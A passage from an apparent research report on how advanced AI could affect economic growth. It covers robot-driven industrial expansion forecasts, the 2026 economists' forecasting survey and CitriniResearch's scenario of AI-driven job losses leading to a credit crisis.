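| Regulation slows AI down | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% |
| The hardest tasks take decades to automate | 10–33% |
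| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research proves harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental laws of physics set a limit | 1–10% |

They argue that regulation could hold AI back only with lasting international agreement, because the potential gains are so large. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports. Smugglers took out blueprints and machines anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans. This is a good example of how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is less relevant to a government that requires a human doctor or judge at home, where evasion is easier to detect.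 Such a rule could keep a task as a bottleneck for decades.

The investment objection is that factories and power stations take time to build, however much money is available. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and has reached about 15% in single years. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, which the authors think AI could help achieve. But this growth would have to be worldwide, with no richer countries to copy technology from or sell to, so China's record is less encouraging than it first appears.

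Physical limits are much further away. The review estimates that Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that cities and other built-up land could expand roughly a hundredfold. If output needed land in proportion, an economy growing 30% a year would reach that land limit in less than 18 years. Physical limits would therefore eventually end explosive growth but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

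The authors calculate that output could still rise about eightfold even if people insisted on human workers for a quarter of all tasks. This assumes that σ is one third, which they consider pessimistic and which is slightly above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. An eightfold rise would be explosive if it happened within eight years, but not if it took twenty.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at 33 to 66% and call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. If the nine objections were independent, their figures would imply a 9 to 57% chance that none of them prevented it. They argue that the true chance is higher because if one objection fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For example, AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others.

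These odds assume AI that can do nearly everything people do, including physical work. If AI can do only remote jobs, the third objection already holds for more than half of the economy, so the odds should be lower unless robots follow soon after.

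## Forethought's forecast of AI-directed factories and robots

Barnett's ceiling on output would hold only until AI could improve or replace in-person work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that this ceiling might not last long. They expect AI first to make human manual workers far more productive, then to run factories where robots build more robots, and eventually to build much smaller machines that reproduce even faster.

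Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper on automated AI research, and Rose Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They expect physical automation to begin after AI has automated desk work and to go more slowly. Their reasons are that physical tasks are more varied, that data on how people do them is expensive to collect, and that building millions of robots takes years, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI millions of times at once. They estimate how fast physical automation would go once it began, but not when robots will be good enough for it to begin.

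### AI directing human workers

In the first stage, a warehouse worker or bricklayer would wear a phone or other sensors, and AI would watch the work and give advice in real time. It could use the same recordings to reorganise a whole factory or coordinate many people on a complicated project. None of this requires robots, so AI that can do any remote job could start immediately.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, from three sources:

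- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double output per worker.
- Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better planning might triple output.
- People who lose desk jobs could take up manual work, which might double the number of manual workers.

These multiply to 12, which they round down. A forum version of *The industrial explosion* gives the timescale as "within a few years".

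Each of these factors looks generous. The best workers in the calculation are three standard deviations above average, and advice through an earpiece can't give other workers their strength or dexterity. Top firms may be more productive partly because they have better workers, in which case multiplying the factors counts the same advantage twice. If 34% of US work is remote and everyone who did it moved to manual work, the manual workforce would grow by about half rather than doubling. More work also requires more machines. In GATE's production formula, a tenfold increase in labour with the same buildings and equipment raises output by a factor of only 4.5.

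But a much smaller gain would still matter. At a σ of 0.5, Barnett's ceiling rises in proportion to the amount of in-person work, so if AI doubled what in-person workers get done, the ceiling would rise from 1.5 to 3 times today's output. Such a doubling seems more plausible in a warehouse than in a nursery or hospital ward, where much of the value comes from the time someone spends with a child or patient.

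### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect firms to turn to robots once human workers reach the limit of their efficiency. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, until the network could reproduce all of its own equipment without human labour. No single robot would copy itself. They use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology.

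One estimate starts with US manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would need about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as that capital. Replacing the human workers would add costs, but the factories could run day and night. If AI management then made them two to four times as productive, their capital would double in about a year or less.

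The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked round the clock and matched a highly productive worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because doubling the number of robots would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human engineers and managers. They put less weight on this method, and their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doubling times.

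The factory calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). He uses US data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could double if machines did all the work. Doubling would take about a year if all output went into expansion, and about two years if people consumed some of it. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, it would take just over two years.

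The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory method. Binder's figure also describes an economy that already specialises in machinery and metals. He estimates that the US, which produces mostly services and consumer goods, would take several years to specialise in this way.

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This seems right, since the calculation assumes that machines can do every job. Binder more or less agrees. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

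### How many doublings it would take

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. IFR's *New World Robotics Data* gives a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees. These two figures imply that there are about 330 million factory workers. The number of robots would have to double about six times to equal the number of workers.

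Factory workers are only a small part of the manual workforce. GATE starts with 3.6 billion workers worldwide. If two-thirds of them do in-person work, the same share as in Barnett's count of US tasks, there are 2.4 billion in-person workers. Humanoids would also start from a much lower base than industrial robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025.

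| Starting stock | Human workforce to match | Doublings | Years, doubling annually | Years, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million industrial robots | 330 million factory workers | 6.0 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 million industrial robots | 2.4 billion in-person workers | 8.9 | 9 | 18 |
| 100,000 humanoids | 2.4 billion in-person workers | 14.6 | 15 | 29 |

At the 9% growth of 2025, even matching the factory workers would take 49 years.

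A robot that worked day and night might replace three people, which would save one or two doublings. But most of today's 5 million robots repeat a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint thousands of times. The years in the table therefore count from whenever robots can do a person's job, not from 2025.

Davidson and Hadshar think the doublings would speed up, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, the nine doublings in the middle row would take a little over five years instead of nine. But they found no trustworthy cost data for robots, so they based the range on other industries.

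The last stage in Davidson and Hadshar's forecast is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale. Small organisms can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for self-reproducing machines. These examples show that living things can reproduce that fast, but they are little evidence of whether anyone could design machines as small as fruit flies that can do industrial work, such as helping to build a power station, so a forecast for the next few decades shouldn't rely on this stage.

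### Factories, materials and permits

Denain and Rivière (2026) make a more concrete estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* by looking at factories and parts. They put production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids, doubling every six months. They doubt this pace is a reliable guide to future growth, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

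Denain and Rivière then suppose that at the end of 2027 robots become able to do most manual jobs and demand becomes practically unlimited. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current reducer production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

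If production stayed at 10 million a year, it would take 33 years to make as many humanoids as there are factory workers. Robots would therefore have a limited effect on the economy until production had grown well beyond 10 million a year. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) is much more optimistic. He thinks robot production could reach a billion a year within about five years, mainly by converting car factories. He puts current production at about 10,000 a year, so it would have to grow tenfold every year for five years. The fastest wartime expansion in Denain and Rivière's comparison, of American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, was less than fivefold a year.

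Raw materials look like a weaker constraint over the long run. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people use materials more efficiently, find substitutes and mine poorer deposits. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, which would hardly slow growth. Shortages could still cause delays in particular places. The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast on energy and resources, notes that China has placed export controls on rare earths and that copper is approaching record prices as companies build data centres.

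Energy is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil. Switching to electricity would avoid this, but growth would be slower. He assumes each robot uses about 1 kilowatt, so 2.4 billion robots running constantly would use roughly two-thirds as much electricity as the world now generates.

Permits could limit construction even if AI made labour much cheaper. Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* puts labour at about 30% of the cost of a new home, so cutting wages by 80% would reduce the total by only about a quarter. The builder would still need land and permission to build. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for a country to hold back. This is more convincing for steel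 or robots, which a firm can make wherever permits are easiest to get, than for homes and hospitals, which must be near the people who use them.

### What robots could do in late 2026

The best recent evidence from factories comes from Google DeepMind, which announced the robot-control model Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), humanoids running the model worked on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. DeepMind reports a 96% success rate in this pilot, but nobody outside the company has verified that figure.

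If a robot handled 1,000 parts in a shift at that rate, it would get 40 wrong. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports. His colleague Carolina Parada said developers have to choose between high accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Agility, a maker of humanoids, has reached that level in some specific applications but not with a general-purpose robot. (That figure measures uptime, so it isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's success rate.)

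*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an independent review from earlier in the year, assessed robots task by task and found a similar pattern. Robots were picking items in real warehouses with over 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, can handle books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it is a fixed arm in an area closed to people. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, and furniture assembly was still at an early research stage. On building sites, robots mostly did single steps such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying, because the surroundings change constantly.

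Household tasks are also difficult for robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at 12% of household tasks, against 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% to the best team's result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities. BEHAVIOR-1K also runs in a simulator, so the figure doesn't measure robots in actual homes, although the AI Index calls these real household tasks. Rivière and Denain found that robots could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes, though not yet well enough for wide commercial use.

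They consider adapting to new objects and places the main obstacle to wider use. More data should help, but there is far less of it for physical work than for desk work. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that DeepMind's training included 5,000 hours of touch data, about as much as one person would generate in two and a half years of full-time work. DeepMind supplements its real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials, which another model, Gemini 4 Argon, generates from a filmed scene. If that works for unfamiliar settings as well as for bins of car parts, remote-capable AI could do much of the work of training robots. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that the pace of real-world experiments would still limit robotics research.

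### If physical work follows quickly or slowly

Suppose first that remote-capable AI solves most of these problems within a few years. AI-directed workers would raise physical output while factories prepared to mass-produce robots, which would then take over the tasks that still limited output. If output rose tenfold in five years, growth would average 58% a year. AI limited to remote work would then be a short stage before nearly full automation, and the odds that Erdil and Besiroglu give for explosive growth would be more relevant than Barnett's ceiling.

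In the slow case, robots would spread more like self-driving taxis. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says Waymo basically has working technology but will still take years to make most taxis driverless, because it has to wait for factories and regulators. The speaker thinks humanoids are nowhere near good enough yet. If AI did all remote work, half of the displaced workers moved to in-person work, and AI direction made in-person workers 20% more productive, output would reach about 2.3 times today's level at a σ of 0.5. Over twenty years, that is growth of 4.2% a year, which is still on the moderate path.

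The evidence from 2026 suggests that robots will automate some industries faster than others. Warehouses and car plants can arrange their work around a robot, so they could automate many jobs within a few years of AI being able to do any remote job. Care, repairs and construction will probably take much longer. Growth would then depend increasingly on those slower industries, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

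## The 2026 forecasting survey and the case for moderate growth

Most economists expect much slower growth than the models of self-building factories and multiplying AI workers predict. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the median economist still expects the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% without it.

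The economists may have given such a low number because they have good reasons to think that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. Or they may have answered as if the AI were less capable, or less widely used, than the question assumed.

### The respondents and the three scenarios

The final sample contains 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and took eight hours on average. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to account for this changed the results little. Two of the survey's designers, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, have also co-written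 papers on how AI could cause explosive growth, so there is little reason to suspect that the design favoured forecasts of modest growth.

The researchers described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked how likely each was:

| Scenario | Examples of remote work | Examples of physical work | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
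| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days | Robots do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerks | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do so as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or other obstacles might delay its use. Respondents therefore had to judge how much employers would use it.

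The rapid scenario assumes more than AI that can do any remote job, because it also includes capable robots. But respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so their answers are closer to the remote-job case.

Each respondent forecast growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, first without assuming any scenario and then under each one. For the rapid scenario, they also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that growth would be lower, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that it would be higher.

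### What they expect

The forecasts for annual US growth in 2045–49 were:

| Group | Median, all things considered | Median, rapid scenario | Middle half of rapid forecasts | Typical respondent's 80% range, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
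| General public | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

The study's headline figure of "around 4%" pools the economists with the AI experts in the second row, although the two groups differ quite a lot. A quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10% a year or more in the rapid scenario, but no group's median is close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth. It is hard to tell how likely respondents thought growth that fast was, because the researchers cut off the combined distributions at 10%.

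Forecasts for work and wealth differ more from recent experience. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expects that share to fall to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Ageing explains part of the fall, since participation also drops in the slow scenario, to 59.2%. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 points, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Half of the economists expected between 50% and 60% in the rapid scenario, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected about 36% or less.

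The richest tenth of households owned 71% of US wealth in 2023. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects their share to reach 80% by 2050, a level last reached in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. In this scenario, the labour share falls from 55% to 45%, and median household income grows only 0.8% a year after inflation, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000, although the economy more than doubles in size.

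Another expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but expected growth of 3.0% a year in that scenario for 2025–29, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. The two panels had different members, so the differences may not reflect a change of mind. Still, the results suggest that economists can become much more optimistic about AI without becoming more optimistic about growth in the next few years.

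### Why they expect slow change

The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, all of which became available long before they had much effect on productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, or the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

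The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the argument about diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products and change how they work. AI laboratories can invent methods quickly, but the later stages depend on how fast people, firms and laws change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

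Their main historical example is the electric factory. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after firms had redesigned their buildings and production lines to use a separate motor for each machine.

This is good evidence against expecting an immediate boom, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. AI that can do any remote job could help plan the new factory and train its staff, which a motor couldn't do, and Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would require less reorganisation. The argument applies better to obstacles that more capable AI doesn't automatically remove, such as a licensing rule or a manager's fear of being blamed for mistakes. It also concerns the speed of the change more than its eventual size.

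*The Great Inflection*, a debate in Asterisk, includes a related argument. US growth has stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification, modern chemistry and computers. None of these visibly changed the growth rate, so perhaps AI won't either. Tamay Besiroglu replies that AI that can substitute for human labour could raise growth substantially, at least for a while. The historical record is a sensible starting point for forecasting the effect of an ordinary new tool, but it contains no technology that could do the work of a third of the economy and be copied as fast as firms could install computers.

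Bottlenecks are another reason to expect modest growth, and they would limit the size of the eventual gain as well as its speed. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. This would add about 0.9 points a year to growth if spread over twenty years. In Barnett's formula, a gain that small requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.2. Output would double if σ were 0.5.

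### Acemoglu's estimate and its descendants

People often cite Acemoglu's estimate in support of moderate growth, but he was answering a different question. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out the assumptions behind it:

- AI can affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
- Firms find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
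- Automation saves 27% of the labour cost of each task.

Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%. Labour makes up only a little over half of costs, so the total saving is about 0.7%. Acemoglu's 2024 draft put the productivity gain over the decade at 0.71%. His later estimate was 0.66%, which he lowered to 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, such as those where the right decision depends heavily on context.

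The calculation is reasonable for AI that takes over about one task in twenty, but AI that could do any remote job would change every number in it. If firms automated all of the 20% of tasks, with the same savings, the gain would be about 3%, or 0.3 points a year, and it would be larger still if AI could do every remote task. Acemoglu's result depends on limited near-term automation, so we cannot use it to estimate the effects of such AI.

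Several other modest forecasts reuse his method or his numbers. According to Cunningham, the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe is 0.2 points a year, based on almost the same three figures. European Central Bank researchers apply the same framework to the euro area and get about 0.3 points. Arnon's forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model also uses the 23% figure. These institutions agree partly because they make the same assumption about how much work firms can profitably automate, so their forecasts shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

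In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek made a somewhat more generous assumption and estimated roughly forty times the extra growth that Acemoglu expects, even though their AI only assists people. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which raises output by 18% over ten years. They then add one percentage point a year to growth because the same workers also produce new ideas, and output nearly doubles over twenty years.

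### What adoption looks like in 2026

So far, the evidence on adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. That is fast for a new technology, but much slower than the rise in AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index. The share is also a poor measure of how intensively firms use AI, since a firm may count as a user even if AI does only a tiny part of its work.

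McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that report any effect on operating profit has stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of AI's economic benefits. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers, and the economy gains even though profits don't rise. But one would expect at least some of the newer adopters to profit before their competitors caught up.

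Software is the most informative case, because programmers have used AI more than almost anyone. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If the two percentages applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may be of little use, or developers may still spend just as long deciding what to build and testing it.

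These results suggest that time saved on one task doesn't necessarily become extra output. They are weaker evidence about an AI that could do any remote job, because it would also test the software and decide what to build, as well as a competent person could. But it couldn't give users more time to try new programs, so downloads might still be a bottleneck.

Low adoption may also partly reflect how unreliable today's AI is, and firms might be more willing to adopt a system as good as their own accountants.

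### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham concludes from his review that forecasters mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Of the 14 forecasts he lists, the two that assume AI eventually does all work are by far the highest. Korinek and Suh expect 18 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Epoch's GATE model gives about 30. None of the other 12 exceeds 2.8. These low forecasts are weak evidence that growth would stay low if AI could cheaply replace most labour, because most of them don't cover that case.

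Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They divide the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each respondent's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16% |
| Each respondent's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

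Economists' disagreement is overwhelmingly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Most of the variation, however, comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

The calculation has a weakness that favours this conclusion. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one, although economists disagree most about how to divide their probability between those two. Half of them give the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, while half give the rapid scenario between 7% and 20%. The calculation counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The distortion is probably small, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

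The forecasts for 2045–49 have a bigger problem. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so respondents had to imagine how it would develop over the following fifteen to twenty years. Two economists who both assumed the rapid scenario could have imagined very different AI by 2050, and the calculation would count that difference, too, as a disagreement about economics.

The two conclusions can also both be true, because they describe different groups of forecasters. In Cunningham's list, Acemoglu assumes that firms automate 4.6% of tasks in ten years, while Korinek and Suh's baseline reaches full automation in twenty. Such different assumptions about capability are bound to explain most of the gap. Most of the survey's economists think rapid progress would add about a percentage point to growth, so their forecasts depend little on how likely they think it is. By contrast, Karger and colleagues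 give a hypothetical example in which two forecasters expect 6% and 8% growth in a rapid scenario and a little over 2% otherwise, and the difference between the scenarios accounts for 89% of the variation.

The survey suggests that even if forecasters agreed about AI's capabilities, including whether it could do any remote job, they would still disagree substantially about growth.

### Did the respondents accept the premise?

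Their other answers suggest that they accepted the AI capabilities in the rapid scenario but did not expect widespread deployment. In that scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24% of US working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. So twenty years after AI has become as cheap and reliable as people at most cognitive tasks, workers would still spend more than a third of their working time without its help.

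The forecasts for occupations are more surprising. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerks by 2030. Yet the economists expect white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same as today, while blue-collar jobs fall from 13% to 8%. Perhaps they expect people to supervise AI in these white-collar jobs, or cheaper legal and business services to create enough demand to keep as many people employed. Otherwise, it is hard to see what these workers would do. Superforecasters and AI experts expect the white-collar share to fall to 16% and 18% respectively.

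The price of AI may explain some of the caution about the first few years. The scenario only requires AI to cost no more than a person, so a firm that replaces a worker with AI may save nothing at first. That is compatible with modest growth before 2030, but modest growth is harder to defend for the late 2040s. If the price of computing continued to halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the same AI work would cost about 1/250 as much in 2050 as in 2030.

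The survey's design may also have encouraged caution. The forecasting page prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Superforecasters cited historical trends more than anything else. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh every obstacle. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

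If growth changed smoothly between the two forecast periods, the economists' median forecasts imply a US economy about 40% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. That is close to Barnett's 50% gain at a σ of 0.5 if no displaced workers move. Their forecast is therefore quite plausible for AI limited to remote work, if bottlenecks are strong and adoption takes a couple of decades. But it seems too low for the scenario they were given, in which robots could also take over much of the in-person work.

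The survey is better evidence that growth could be moderate than that it will be moderate. Its respondents gave credible reasons to expect delays, but few of their answers for 2050 describe an economy in which employers have handed most remote work to AI.

### Moderate growth and stability

Growth of 3.5% a year is within historical experience. The US averaged about 4% between 1951 and 1973, and the last decade in which it averaged more than 3.5% was 1992 to 2001. But this report's definition of the moderate path also requires institutions to remain intact.

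The economists don't expect mass unemployment. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 in the rapid scenario is 6%, against 8% among the AI experts. The rate is low partly because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. A country where 55% of adults are in the labour force and the richest tenth of households own 80% of the wealth could be stable, as the US was with similar figures at different times. The US has never had both at once while workers received only 45% of national income.

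Policy might soften the change, but the economists don't expect very much from the measure they favour most, retraining displaced workers. About 72% support it. In the rapid scenario, they expect labour force participation to fall by more than three percentage points by 2030, and they estimate that retraining would raise it by one. Several worried that AI could advance faster than people could retrain.

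A moderate median can also come from averaging very different futures. One economist wrote that humanity might lose control of AI in the rapid scenario, which could destroy most of civilisation and bring growth down to zero. Someone who thought such a collapse fairly likely, and a boom equally likely, might give a central forecast close to 3%. None of the main questions covered the probability of a collapse or a financial crisis.

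The forecasts also leave out the years from 2030 to 2044. Output could double in those years without changing the answers for the late 2040s, as long as growth then returned to 3.5%. Within each forecast period, respondents gave only a five-year average. If output fell by 4% in one year and then grew by 5% in each of the next four, average growth would be 3.1%, close to the 3.3% that the median economist expects for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario. A 4% fall would be deeper than the US suffered in any year of the 2008 financial crisis.

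## The Citrini scenario: job loss, falling demand and a credit crisis

The growth models and the survey contain little about financial crises. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a widely read essay by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, describes how AI could cause one. The firm calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

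AI doesn't fail or turn on people in this scenario. It works as well as investors had hoped, and that causes the trouble:

1. Companies replace office workers with AI, and their profits rise.
2. People who lose well-paid jobs, or expect to, spend less.
3. Companies that sell to them earn less, so they cut costs by automating more work.
4. Loans to software companies fail, and lenders begin to doubt the mortgages of professionals whose incomes have fallen.

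CitriniResearch describes the first three steps as a loop with "no natural brake".

The essay came out on Sunday, 22 February 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the essay may have helped cause that week's fall in the stock market. Investors evidently found the story plausible enough to worry about, but their reaction is not evidence that the loop would work as described.

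### From lay-offs to lower spending

In the scenario, software companies suffer first. By late 2025, coding agents are good enough that a large customer can threaten to build its own software, and one supplier gives a 30% discount to keep a contract. ServiceNow charges per user, so customers that cut 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI.

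AI shopping agents do similar damage to businesses that depend on commissions and customers' inertia. For example, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1%. On a $400,000 home, the buyer's agent earns at least $6,000 less, but the buyer or seller keeps that money and can spend it on something else. The essay discusses the loss much more than the gain.

CitriniResearch estimates that white-collar workers make up half of US employment and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurant meals. It assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. If the people who lost their jobs were typical white-collar workers and stopped all such spending, the direct effect would be only 1.5%. The rest would have to come from job losses among the best paid and from people who keep their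 jobs but save more for fear of losing them. Both are plausible, though that fear could fade quickly if lay-offs slowed.

Labour market data from 2026 only weakly supports the first link. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied to the essay within two days in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). In the same week, however, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI.

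In August, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is compatible with companies hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff. If so, the early harm would fall mostly on people who don't yet have mortgages, unlike in the scenario. None of these figures can show what would happen if AI could do experienced workers' jobs too.

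### Where the saved wages go

CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The $30 million its employees have lost is split equally between AI suppliers and the company. The suppliers use their half to pay for chips, electricity, buildings and their own staff, or keep it as profit. The company can use its half to lower its prices, invest, pay dividends or pay tax.

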